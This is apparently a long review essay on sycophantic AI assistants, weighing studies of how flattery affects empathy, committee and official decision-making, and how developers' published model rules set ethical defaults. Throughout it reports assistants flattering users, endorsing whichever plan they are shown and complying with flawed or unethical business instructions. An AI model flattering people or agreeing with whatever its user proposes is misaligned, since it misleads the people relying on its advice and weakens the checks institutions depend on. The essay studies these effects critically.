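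Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only about 3% of their conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. During the ban, some asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues instead. An assistant can evidently replace small conversations like these without flattering the user. This may be why Ibrahim and colleagues found no change in time spent with others, since their sycophantic and neutral assistants would both have replaced such conversations.

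Participants knew they were giving up AI, so some may have made an effort to see friends. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group, although Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for this difference. Participants had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so people who depend on it heavily may not have signed up. If the result holds up, making assistants less flattering would not be enough to bring back the conversations they replace.

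## Do people become less empathetic?

If assistants replace some conversations with friends and relatives, people may get less practice at understanding and comforting others. Whether this makes them less empathetic depends on what we mean by empathy. Suppose a friend has just lost her job. Working out that she feels humiliated is perspective-taking, feeling some of that humiliation yourself is emotional sharing, and wanting her to be all right is concern. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) divides empathy similarly. These parts don't always occur together. A con artist, for example, can be very good at perspective-taking without caring about anyone.

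Ibrahim and colleagues found no decline in people's perspective-taking after one conversation with a flattering assistant. Perspective-taking seems to be the only part of empathy that researchers have tested after such conversations. Nobody appears to have tested whether flattery makes people share others' feelings less or care less about their welfare.

A decline in emotional sharing might not be bad. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) cites Paul Bloom's argument that empathy is biased and a poor guide to moral action. A doctor who cares about patients without sharing their panic may treat them better. A decline in perspective-taking or concern would be harder to defend.

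### Does friction teach empathy?

The main argument for expecting a decline comes from Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Perry's two-page commentary, *In defense of social friction* (2026), appeared in *Science* alongside the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. According to TechCentral.ie's *AI flattery undermining our ability to handle criticism, study finds* (2026), Perry argues that people are not perfectly attuned to one another, and that the resulting friction teaches them to take responsibility for their behaviour and deepens their moral understanding. A flattering assistant offers no friction, so people who rely on it do not learn in this way.

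It's unclear whether people learn from misunderstanding each other. A sister who says "you made my birthday about yourself" has told you something useful. But a boss who humiliates people in meetings mostly teaches them to keep quiet, and a couple can repeat the same argument about the washing-up for twenty years without understanding each other any better. Friction probably teaches perspective-taking only when it shows how the other person feels and the listener is calm enough to take that in.

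Therapists use this kind of helpful friction. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* gives the example of a patient who fears having caught HIV from a door handle. A skilled clinician arranges experiences that contradict the fear, while a sycophantic model may go along with it by listing unlikely ways the patient could have been infected. However, clinicians choose what to contradict and when, which relatives rarely do during a quarrel.

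People may learn very little from experience without feedback. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, asked people to comfort chatbots that played someone in distress. Among those who had three conversations without feedback, only 2.9% reliably improved and 1.6% got worse. Three four-minute chats provide far less experience than years of friendship, but the result suggests that people need to find out what they did wrong.

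Perry's argument also assumes that assistants remove a lot of friction. In the three-week trial, flattery did not measurably reduce the time people spent with others, so they presumably still had plenty of disagreements. However, they could take the quarrels in which a friend would have criticised them to the assistant instead, and flattering replies seldom mention the other person's side. Dana Calacci, who studies the social impact of AI at Pennsylvania State University, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model (*AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*).

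Some people have nobody safe to disagree with. A teenager whose parents mock them, or someone with a violent partner, may have to choose between telling an assistant and telling no one. Perry is especially worried about young and isolated people, because an agreeable assistant could leave them in an echo chamber. The same person may gain the most from a patient listener and have the fewest people to correct what the assistant tells them. In *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?*, an analysis of YouTube comments about AI companions, one commenter was glad that "My husband will disagree with me about things". Disagreement is easier to value when it comes from a partner who is kind about it. Perry's argument is therefore most convincing for people who have honest friends and use an assistant to avoid them.

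### Do habits with AI carry over to people?

People might also become less considerate by practising inconsiderate habits on AI. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this "norm leakage" in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*. Assistants respond helpfully to blunt orders, so users may stop being polite to them and later treat their colleagues the same way.

The paper is a review with no experiment of its own, and it is mainly about manners and how demanding people are. Gu and colleagues suggest that flattery makes the problem worse, because people whose assistant never pushes back may start to find it frustrating when humans do. This is plausible, but the experiments they cite on how habits carry over did not vary the amount of flattery.

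*People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered studies with 1,261 people. Participants spent two and a half minutes working with a partner to write a funny caption for a photo. The partner was always GPT-4, but some participants thought it was an AI and others thought it was a person called Alex. They then rated a caption, "Im bearly full!", that they believed another participant had written. Those who thought they had worked with an AI rated the caption lower (d = 0.24 in the first study).

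They had also been more demanding towards their partner, though not significantly less polite. But the experiment had no group that worked alone, so it can't show whether the AI made people harsher or "Alex" made them kinder. Participants gave their ratings straight afterwards, so Tey and colleagues don't know how long the effect lasts. Giving a stranger's joke a lower rating is also different from not caring about the stranger.

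*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) found an effect on cooperation in two experiments with 4,171 people. Participants played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players earn more if both cooperate than if neither does, but each earns the most by betraying a partner who cooperates. Their partner was always a simple program, though some participants thought it was a person and others thought it was a bot. Everyone then played ten rounds with a new partner, who was nearly always a real person.

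Participants who thought they had started with a bot cooperated less with the new person. In the second experiment, their odds of cooperating were 26% lower, which would reduce a cooperation rate of 60% to about 53%. The drop was larger in the first experiment, but those participants were also more likely to doubt that their new partner was human.

Before the first game, participants reported less empathy for a bot than for a person, and this partly explained why they cooperated less later. But this does not show that they felt less empathy for people, because the analysis did not use their empathy for the second partner. It's also reasonable to feel little compassion for a simple program. Gu and colleagues make the result sound more worrying than it is when they write that interacting with bots "diminishes empathic concern and perspective-taking".

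The program most like a flatterer cooperated in every round, however badly the participant behaved. People exploited it more when they thought it was a bot. But participants who had played with it later cooperated more with a new person than did those whose first partner had made random choices. A partner that always cooperated therefore did not make people more selfish in this game. In the second experiment, the extra cooperation faded by about the third round. It lasted until about the fifth when the first partner was a program that copied the participant's previous move, and so punished betrayal. This loosely fits Perry's view that some resistance is useful.

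Gu and colleagues also describe research by Kim and McGill that comes closer to measuring concern for others. When artificial agents displayed social and emotional abilities, people saw actual humans as less human and became more tolerant of their mistreatment. This result concerns humanlike AI, which is not necessarily sycophantic.

*Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* is more sceptical and says it is unclear whether the way people treat assistants affects how they treat each other. Gu and colleagues accept that the effects may not last and that some people may instead practise patience with AI. To test whether flattery matters, researchers could give people either a flattering or a neutral version of the same assistant, then have them judge a stranger's work a week later.

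### Why do AI replies seem compassionate?

In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 people compared replies to personal experiences and found the AI's replies more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when they knew who had written each one. This was partly because the AI seemed better at conveying understanding, validation and care.

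Doctors often do worse than AI in comparisons of empathy. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* describes a study in which clinicians rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers to patients as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of physicians' answers. The questions came from an online forum, where doctors may have had little time to express empathy.

Here too, the results differ between parts of empathy. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), 641 people rated relationship advice on a five-point scale. GPT-4's advice scored higher than human advice for appearing to recognise the reader's emotional state (4.08 against 3.56) and to want to engage with it (4.23 against 3.92), but not for appearing to share it.

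Flattery may account for some of AI's high empathy ratings, because *The Social Sycophancy Scale* found that replies people considered sycophantic also tended to seem empathetic. Someone who has behaved badly might feel more understood by "anyone would have done the same" than by a reply that shows a better understanding of them.

People often rate a reply lower when they learn that it came from AI. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with more than 6,000 people, in which participants rated the same AI-written messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a person had written them. Participants also gave lower ratings when they suspected that a person had used AI to help write a message. The effect came mainly from messages that emphasised emotional sharing and care. A plausible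 explanation is that people can believe an assistant has understood their problem, but find it hard to believe that it shares their feelings.

Labels made little difference in Festor and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because participants judged advice written for somebody else. Rubin and colleagues instead had people describe their own emotional experiences and wait for a reply. People may care more about who is comforting them when they need comfort themselves.

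In the first three experiments by Wenger and colleagues, participants chose between human and AI replies that were honestly labelled. They picked a human reply 57% to 62% of the time, yet rated the AI replies more highly. In the second experiment, where undergraduates wrote the human replies, the AI replies scored 0.83 points higher for empathy on a 7-point scale. In the third, where trained crisis responders and other people selected for their skill wrote them, the gap was only 0.18 points. AI may therefore be much better than the average person at comforting people, but only slightly better than someone who is good at it.

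### Receiving comfort and giving it

Being comforted by an assistant gives people little practice at empathy. Someone who tells an assistant about a bad day thinks about their own feelings throughout. With a friend, they would sometimes have to notice that the friend was having a bad day too, ask about it and listen. People might still learn better ways of comforting others from the assistant's example.

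People can also feel empathy for chatbots. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025), people felt considerably more empathy for a chatbot that expressed strong emotions than for one that did not (d of about 0.96 for sharing its apparent feelings and 0.65 for perspective-taking). The experiment measured empathy only towards the chatbot, so it doesn't show whether empathising with a chatbot helps people understand their friends.

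### Can an AI coach help?

Kumar and colleagues built an AI coach to improve people's empathy rather than supply it. In their preregistered trial, 968 Americans each had three text conversations with chatbots that played people facing difficulties, such as losing a job or having a parent with cancer. Between conversations, some participants received personal feedback from the coach, some watched two short videos by a human expert, some got both, and the rest got neither.

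The researchers scored how well participants encouraged the other person to talk, acknowledged their emotions and showed understanding. They subtracted points when participants gave unsolicited advice, dismissed emotions or turned the conversation to themselves.

| Training | Average gain over no training (standard deviations) | Participants who reliably improved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.9% |
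| Videos | 0.55 | 9.0% |
| AI coach | 0.98 | 21.6% |
| Both | 1.26 | 26.3% |

The average gain from coaching was large, but only about a fifth of coached participants reliably improved. A person's score varies a lot between conversations, so only a big change counts as reliable.

GPT-4o played the people in difficulty, coached the participants and scored them, so participants may partly have learned to please it. To check this, the team asked 150 other people to compare pairs of conversations. When the scores differed by five points, they chose the higher-scoring conversation 73% of the time. Coaching raised scores by an average of 2.9 points. The team estimates that an observer would prefer the coached version about two-thirds of the time, but its own fitted curve implies about 58%.

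The coaching changed what people said but may not have changed what they felt. How empathetic participants considered themselves had almost no relation to how well they comforted others. After their conversations, 87% believed they had shown a good deal of understanding, while GPT-4o judged that 9% had done so effectively. Surveys that ask users whether AI has made them less empathetic would therefore be poor evidence of whether it has.

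The scoring also treats unsolicited advice as a mistake. That makes sense when someone's parent has just died, but a friend who has treated their brother badly may need to hear that even if they haven't asked. A coach that taught people only to acknowledge feelings could make them more sycophantic friends. A coach could instead teach people to acknowledge a friend's hurt and still disagree, but the trial did not include conflicts in which the person being supported was at fault.

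The flattering assistants in the live chats and the three-week trial also ran on GPT-4o, with different instructions. The effect on empathy therefore probably depends a good deal on what developers build an assistant to do. Kumar and colleagues mention promising work on AI coaching for conflict resolution and counselling. But their trial took about 20 minutes and tested participants immediately afterwards, so it doesn't show whether participants became better at comforting their friends.

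No study has yet shown a lasting fall in empathy among people who use flattering assistants. A good way to test for one would be to follow users for months and then ask their friends whether they feel understood.

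## How could agreeable assistants weaken judgement inside institutions?

Officials, managers and judges are presumably about as easy to flatter as anyone else, but an institution doesn't have to act on what one person believes. Colleagues can object, a superior can refuse to sign, and a court can overturn the result. Flattery damages an institution's judgement only if these checks fail to catch the resulting mistakes. The argument that this happens is mostly extrapolated from experiments on individuals, few of whom were making decisions at work.

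### From a flattered official to a bad decision

Suppose an official in a city's housing department drafts a plan to replace yearly safety inspections with a form that landlords fill in themselves. The plan could go wrong in four steps:

1. The official asks an assistant about the draft, and it calls the plan practical and well balanced.
2. Feeling that the draft has already had a second opinion, the official doesn't show it to an inspector, who would have pointed out that the worst landlords will lie.
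3. The inspector objects at a meeting, but the official has a polished answer to every point, so everyone else stays quiet.
4. After a fire, the city council asks why the department trusted landlords. Nobody can explain, because the assistant wrote the justification.

The first step has the most evidence, though most of it concerns personal conflicts. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested something closer to office work. It gave four models, all from late 2025 or earlier, 30 business scenarios with deliberately flawed instructions. Some instructions were impossible, such as moving half of a drink's bottle customers to a new format while keeping all of the bottle sales. Others were unethical, such as inventing a reason for missing a client's deadline. Some models challenged the flaws and others tended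 to comply, so a manager's chance of getting a warning depends partly on which assistant the company has bought.

The second step is less certain. In the three-week trial described earlier, a flattering assistant made people more inclined to bring it their personal problems, but people at work often have no choice about whom to consult. A hospital, for example, won't usually change how it gives a drug because one doctor got a favourable answer from an AI assistant. Flattering assistants are more likely to replace informal consultation, such as showing a colleague an early draft, which no rule requires and which often happens when a plan is still easy to change.

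Flattery could even strengthen dissent. If the inspector asks an assistant about the plan, it will probably say that the inspector's doubts are well founded and help write the objection. A nervous junior employee might then speak up for the first time. But both sides might also come to the meeting surer of themselves and less willing to change position. Dissent seems most likely to weaken when only the senior person uses an assistant, or when junior staff ask it how to carry out the boss's plan but not whether the plan is any good.

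An official who argued with the assistant and rewrote its draft can probably defend the decision, but one who pasted the draft into a memo may not remember what it contained.

Even if each of the last three steps followed from the previous one half the time, only one endorsed plan in eight would go through all three. That would still be many plans at an institution that approves thousands, but a large effect on individuals could have a much smaller effect on decisions.

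### Five committee members and one assistant

Another weakness of committees is that their members use each other's confidence as a guide. Suppose five people at a hospital must decide whether to keep a scarce drug on the wards or in the central pharmacy. Four have drafted memos in favour of the wards, and each is 60% sure. The fifth, a pharmacist who knows the drug spoils when it gets warm, is 90% sure it belongs in the pharmacy.

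If they have independent reasons, start with no preference as a group and take each other's confidence at face value, they can combine their views by multiplying odds. With p as the confidence of each of the other four:

odds that the pharmacist is right = (0.9 / 0.1) / (p / (1 − p))⁴

At 60%, this gives odds of 9 / 5.06, or about 1.8 to 1, so the committee should narrowly side with the pharmacist. Now suppose the other four each ask an assistant about their own memo, and it praises every memo.

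| Confidence of each of the other four | Combined chance that the pharmacist is right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 64% |
| 65% | 43% |
| 70% | 23% |
| 90% | 0.1% |

In Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, the ordinary assistant raised people's confidence by about five points, which is enough to change the decision here. This example is finely balanced, so small changes matter more than usual. The pharmacist could also tell the others that the drug spoils. But people who are unsure often give way to people who seem sure, which lets a group use what only one member knows. If flattery makes everyone sound sure, the group can't tell who has a good reason to be.

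The assistant would have praised a memo for the pharmacy too, so its four endorsements are not independent evidence for the wards. If all five members had asked it and compared the replies, they would have noticed that it had endorsed both plans. But people seldom show colleagues their private chats, and a committee whose members all drafted the same plan would find no contradiction.

Assistants can also make people's views less independent by giving everyone the same ideas. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, point out that chatbots usually give one answer where a search engine would list several sources, and that different models often answer alike. They cite research in which models from several companies, asked for a metaphor for time, all gave one of two answers. If five committee members each have an independent 70% chance of being right,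 their majority is right about 84% of the time, but if all five copy an assistant that is right 70% of the time, their majority is right only 70% of the time.

The same assistant could therefore entrench members who already have an opinion and make the rest think more alike. A committee might still benefit, since the ordinary assistant that Conlon and Schwardmann tested made people more accurate as well as more alike. It also made them more confident that they had chosen well, even in matters of preference, so committee members would have to remember that some of their agreement came from a shared source. Participants decided alone, so the experiment can't show what would happen in a meeting.

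### Hartzog and Silbey's argument

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors at Boston University, criticise AI much more broadly in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the rule of law, universities and a free press.

Hartzog and Silbey use "institution" to mean the norms and values that people in a field share, as in medicine or journalism. A particular hospital or newspaper is an organisation. A newspaper that stops correcting its errors may keep its staff and offices, but it loses the legitimacy it had from belonging to the institution of journalism. Hartzog and Silbey think healthy institutions have a clear purpose, a hierarchy of roles, real expertise and enough independence to correct themselves.

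They also use the idea of an affordance, which is a use that an object's design invites. A mug, for example, invites people to lift it to their mouths. Their argument is roughly as follows:

1. Institutions stay competent and legitimate because the people in them build up expertise, argue about decisions and learn to work with others who are different from them.
2. The design of AI systems invites people to do less of all three.
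3. People under pressure to save time and money will accept the invitation.
4. Institutions that use AI will therefore become rigid and lose the public's trust.

On expertise, they argue that an institution loses whether AI is right or wrong. If it is right, staff become less skilled, and experienced employees no longer pass on what they know to their successors. If it is wrong, somebody has to find and fix the mistakes. Both problems are real, but a reference book or a junior assistant could cause them too, and the argument does not show that they outweigh AI's benefits.

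Hartzog and Silbey's second claim is that AI "short-circuits" decisions by removing the points at which people reflect and object. When an automated filter decides which medical bills an insurer will pay, a patient may learn only that care now costs more, not whether there was a good reason. Staff who never see the rule can't question it either. An AI system also has no job to lose, so it can't show the courage of a whistleblower. Hartzog and Silbey give the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting a computer's false warning of American missiles. The example is a good argument against automating the report. A sycophantic assistant would pose a different danger, because it might have agreed with the officer on duty whether he doubted the warning or believed it.

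Hartzog and Silbey discuss sycophancy mainly under their third claim, that AI isolates people. They write that sycophancy erodes people's capacity for reflection and empathy, and makes them worse at handling the friction that institutions need to change. Their draft cites sources including a survey on critical thinking at work, a study of emotional interactions with chatbots and an episode of *South Park* in which a character has ChatGPT write texts to his girlfriend. The experiments in earlier sections are better evidence, and they support the claim about reflection more than the one about empathy.

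The paper also cites a survey about "workslop", AI output that creates more work for whoever receives it. About half of recipients came to see the colleague who sent it as less capable and less reliable. This might well damage trust in an office, but the cause is poor work rather than flattery.

Most of the argument would apply even to an assistant that never flattered anyone:

| Harm that Hartzog and Silbey expect | Would a blunt, honest assistant also cause it? |
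|---|---|
| Staff lose skills they no longer practise | Yes |
| Hidden rules replace reasons that people can contest | Yes |
| Nobody is left who might refuse an order | Yes, if it replaces people |
| Colleagues talk to each other less | Probably, though flattery may add to it |
| People become worse at handling disagreement | Much less |

A company that cured its assistant of sycophancy would therefore answer only a small part of their case.

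### Compared to what?

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that Hartzog and Silbey never say what they are comparing AI with. In the abstract of his response, reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he argues that they seem to be comparing it with institutions as they ought to work. Real courts are slow, and many people who need a lawyer can't get one. Perlman notes that comparing imperfect AI help with a competent lawyer is very different from comparing it with no help at all, according to legal scholar Paul Horwitz's Jotwell review of both articles.

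One good objection to the claim that AI will destroy institutions is that an assistant which weakens a well-run court might improve a badly run one. Hartzog and Silbey accept that institutions have been fragile and ineffective for some time. They answer that removing AI wouldn't necessarily fix institutions, but adding it will make them worse. That is a prediction about the average institution, and they support it with examples rather than measurements.

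Horwitz raises two further doubts. The first is that newspapers survived the move from typewriters to computers, so they may survive AI as well. Horwitz grants this but thinks it misses what is valuable in the article, which is its attention to the relationships and hierarchies that hold an institution together. The second is that AI may not have started the problem. In 2020, *New York Times* reporters publicly criticised the editor of the opinion pages, a separate part of the paper, and the publisher gave way to them. Horwitz takes this as a sign that respect for roles and hierarchy was declining well before ChatGPT, and thinks AI is speeding up that decline. If so, institutions would still be in trouble even if assistants were perfectly honest.

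Critics also disagree about how much of AI the argument covers. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises the article but wants "Generative" added to its title, because the argument applies to current approaches rather than every possible kind of AI. Hartzog and Silbey, interviewed by Hendrix (2026) in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, say that in most cases the damage comes from AI working as intended. If so, rules against misuse would do little good, but a different design might help. *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?* (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog, 2026) discusses the case for tools built for a single institution, and the tension between the article's sweeping diagnosis and its more modest remedies. If a tool designed for courts could avoid most of the harm, the phrase "death sentence" is too strong.

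Horwitz suggests that the two sides differ partly in how they treat risk. Perlman wants to weigh costs and benefits case by case, while Hartzog and Silbey can be read as arguing for precaution because the damage could be catastrophic and irreversible. Precaution makes more sense for a decision that is hard to undo, such as dismissing all the experienced staff in a benefits office, than for one that is easy to reverse, such as letting staff use an assistant to check their letters.

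### Who answers for the decision?

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement that leaves nobody responsible for a decision. In their account, civil servants accept limits on their discretion and in return carry little blame for decisions made within the rules. The public can accept this because a chain of responsible people leads from each official up to elected politicians, and everyone in it can gain or lose something, such as a promotion. An AI system has nothing to lose, so an official who justifies a decision by saying "the system recommended it" breaks that chain.

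The break in accountability is harder to see when the assistant only agreed with the official, because formally a person made the decision and can answer for it. But the assistant's approval may have replaced a colleague's review. Unlike the assistant, a colleague who approves the housing plan has a reason to read it carefully, since the council can later call them in and ask why they approved it.

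Officials might also feel less responsible after taking advice from a machine. According to Krügel and colleagues, ChatGPT's advice gave relief to people facing the trolley dilemma, and an official who has to refuse a family's claim for benefits might welcome the same relief. But the experiment did not measure how responsible people felt, so it is weak evidence about officials deciding real cases.

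Schmitz and Bryson do not think AI has to create ethics sinks. They blame decisions about how to design the technology and the organisation around it, and set three conditions for using AI:

- Clear and fair lines of accountability must run through people.
- The people whose work it supports must be able to check that it is working correctly.
- It must not make the bureaucracy less legitimate or less able to look after the public's long-term interests.

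Hartzog and Silbey reply that organisations weaken such rules when money or time is short, and that it is unreasonable to expect everyone to resist the temptation indefinitely. Both positions can be true, because one is about what institutions could do and the other is about what they are likely to do. Flattery also makes the second condition hard to meet. The housing official can easily check whether the assistant quoted the building code correctly, but may never think to check whether it would have praised the opposite plan.

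The third condition matters partly because officials differ. Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that civil servants with different moral dispositions correct and complement one another. One might follow the rules strictly while another looks for exceptions. Schmitz and Bryson worry that widespread use of AI could reduce this variety. A flattering assistant might instead reinforce officials' differences by telling strict and lenient ones alike that their approach is right. Officials would then correct each other less, and the outcome of a claim would depend more on who handled it.

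### Evidence from professionals

Researchers studied how professionals use machine advice long before chatbots existed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which covered work in aviation, medicine and the military. The review found that people sometimes relied too readily on automated systems and sometimes adopted their advice without checking it, a tendency known as automation bias. A later review, mainly of systems that advise doctors, found that relying on them too heavily may lead people to adopt incorrect judgements.

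Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's view, could combine badly with sycophancy, because a sycophantic assistant may only be repeating the user's own view. Suppose a doctor tells an assistant that a patient probably has pneumonia, and the assistant agrees. If the doctor then treats this as an independent finding, they are counting their own guess as evidence that the guess is right.

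Managers do not seem to defer to machines completely. Ozturk Birim and colleagues cite studies in which managers gave algorithmic advice 25% to 30% of the weight in their final decisions. At that weight, a manager who expected to sell 100 units and received a forecast of 200 would plan for about 125 to 130. If a sycophantic assistant had matched the manager's estimate of 100, the manager would still plan for 100 and would probably feel surer of it.

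Some of the best-known tests of AI in legal decisions put it in the judge's place. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The experiment used four versions of a war crimes appeal, varying whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, although it was legally irrelevant. GPT-4o applied precedent correctly regardless of sympathy, as law students had done in the earlier research. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up, reports that other leading models also tended to follow the law.

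An assistant like this could remind a judge of a precedent they had disregarded out of sympathy. But the experiment had only 31 judges across four versions of the case, or about eight per version. The models also weren't responding to a user who had stated a preference. A real judge might tell an assistant, "I'm inclined to let this conviction stand," and ask for a draft opinion. The experiment can't show whether GPT-4o would have mentioned a precedent against that judge's view.

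Other decisions depend less on a fixed rule. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) examines child welfare, where caseworkers reach decisions through repeated discussion and formal procedure. Some uncertainty can remain even after they close a case. The paper finds that language models on their own do not replicate this process. A caseworker who consulted an assistant instead of colleagues would therefore lose part of the process, as well as a second opinion. The study provides less evidence about caseworkers who use an assistant to prepare for those discussions.

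AI can improve deliberation if it asks people to make their reasons clear. Ozturk Birim and colleagues had models look for ambiguities in the 30 business scenarios. In one, a company was about to launch an AI companion. Its constitution banned features that create psychological dependency, but an investor wanted as many users as possible to return every day. A model asked which should take priority, and management experts answered. After the experts resolved such ambiguities, the models' recommendations improved, especially in keeping to the constraints.

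The four models found between 83% and 96% of the ambiguities, but the researchers had given them definitions and examples and told them to find exactly three in each scenario. Another model did most of the grading, and people checked a sample. Still, a manager in a hurry might prefer to avoid a question about which goal comes first, and answering it leaves a reason on record that colleagues can challenge.

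Conlon and Schwardmann cite work by Almog and colleagues in which AI oversight improved experts' decisions. In the field study of military decision-making described earlier, a second, different piece of advice often undid the effect of the first. Both results give some support to using AI as an extra check, provided that it doesn't simply repeat the first person's view.

None of these studies randomly assigned professionals to a flattering or a neutral assistant and then tracked a decision through their organisation. The evidence on professionals shows that machine advice can influence them for better or worse, but it does not show how much harm an agreeable assistant does.

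People outside an institution may trust it more for using AI. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in which consumers rated AI more positively than people for upholding settled moral rules, such as a ban on forced labour in a supply chain. Consumers assumed that a human compliance officer might have hidden motives and that AI did not. The studies measured consumers' opinions, not whether AI enforces rules better. If a company's assistant tends to agree with whichever manager asks, the public could trust the company's compliance checks even though they rarely find anything wrong.

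## What changes when AI developers set the ethical defaults?

An institution that uses an AI assistant takes on moral choices that somebody else made. Suppose a head teacher asks an assistant whether to expel a 14-year-old who brought a knife to school because older boys had threatened him. The assistant might start with the other pupils' safety or with the boy's fear, and it might recommend a punishment or leave that decision to the school. Unless the head teacher asks for a particular approach, the answer follows the assistant's defaults, which the developer largely sets.

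Developers' published rules and a few experiments show what some of these defaults are and how they affect people. The claim that shared defaults harm institutions is still supported mostly by argument.

### Where developers make ethical choices

Developers make some of these choices before release. If a developer tells raters to prefer supportive replies, the model may learn to back the head teacher's first instinct. If it tells them to prefer cautious replies, the model may refer every hard question to a lawyer. The developer also decides what the model should refuse, writes system prompts that users normally don't see, and chooses which product metrics a new version must improve. In the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI gave more weight to users' enthusiasm than to its testers' doubts.

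Developers also publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to write the plan and counts it as a violation if the model first raises ethical questions. This stops the assistant from lecturing adults about a legal business, but it is still a moral choice, because an assistant that brought up addiction might change some founders' minds.

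Companies can change these defaults overnight. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans and those who had not signed in, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The main GPT-6 model on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans stayed the same. That version may already have been less flattering, so Plus and Pro users did not necessarily get more flattery than everyone else. School staff using the free version would have started getting franker advice that day without having asked for it.

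### What the companies' documents require

OpenAI also published a new version of the Model Spec that day, with five core values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. GPT should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Users and developers can explicitly ask it to argue for one side, but it should not guess that they want this, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A head teacher could therefore ask for the best case for expelling the boy, but should get an objective answer if they merely sound keen to expel him.

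*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on user autonomy in which OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against the opposite mistake of privately deciding what somebody "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, GPT can point out that they might regret it, but should not treat its prediction of regret as the user's own decision not to send it.

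In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in the style it still uses. It relies more on character and judgement than the Model Spec, which, as Mowshowitz points out, consists mainly of principles and rules of action. Anthropic tells Claude not to flatter people or tell them white lies, and to encourage independent thinking rather than reliance on Claude. On divisive political questions such as abortion, Claude should by default give balanced information and keep its own opinion to itself. One of Anthropic's reasons is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

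The two companies differ more on what a model should do when it disagrees with an instruction. Anthropic allows Claude to decline on ethical grounds, even when the instruction comes from Anthropic. OpenAI uses a chain of command, in which its own firm limits come first, then developers' instructions, then users'. In March 2026, OpenAI explained that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The chain of command leaves more moral choices to customers, although OpenAI still sets the limits.

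Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct concentrates on human control. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide the company's models from 2027. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that models must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. An assistant could meet all these requirements and still flatter its users, for example by praising whatever a head teacher proposed.

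All three documents describe how a company wants its models to behave, which may differ from how they actually behave. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, and Anthropic found sycophancy in a quarter of the conversations about relationships that it studied.

### From shared defaults to lost judgement

Suppose most schools in a country use assistants that run on the same two or three models. Schools that used to disagree about whether a frightened boy with a knife deserves a second chance now start from similar advice. Head teachers are busy and the advice sounds balanced, so they increasingly adopt it, and local differences fade. The boy's parents can appeal against the school's decision, but they may not know that the school used AI, and they can't question the company whose defaults shaped the decision.

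Schmitz and Bryson see the market moving away from organisations training their own models and towards general-purpose models from a few global providers. They cite the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who compares AI systems to an "indifferent" type of official, but think the systems may not even be indifferent, because they could favour their providers' interests. They also worry that if officials' moral outlooks became less varied, the civil service would be less able to resist extreme policies, including those of a lawfully elected government.

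Variety also has drawbacks. If one school expels the boy and another gives a boy in the same situation a warning, the only reason may be that the head teachers have different temperaments. A shared default could make such decisions fairer. But it could also make mistakes harder to catch, because the people reviewing a decision might use the same assistant as the people who made it.

Suppose a school gets 10% of its expulsion decisions wrong, and an appeal panel would get 10% of the same cases wrong. With e as the error rate and r as the correlation between the two bodies' errors:

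P(both wrong) = e² + r × e × (1 − e)

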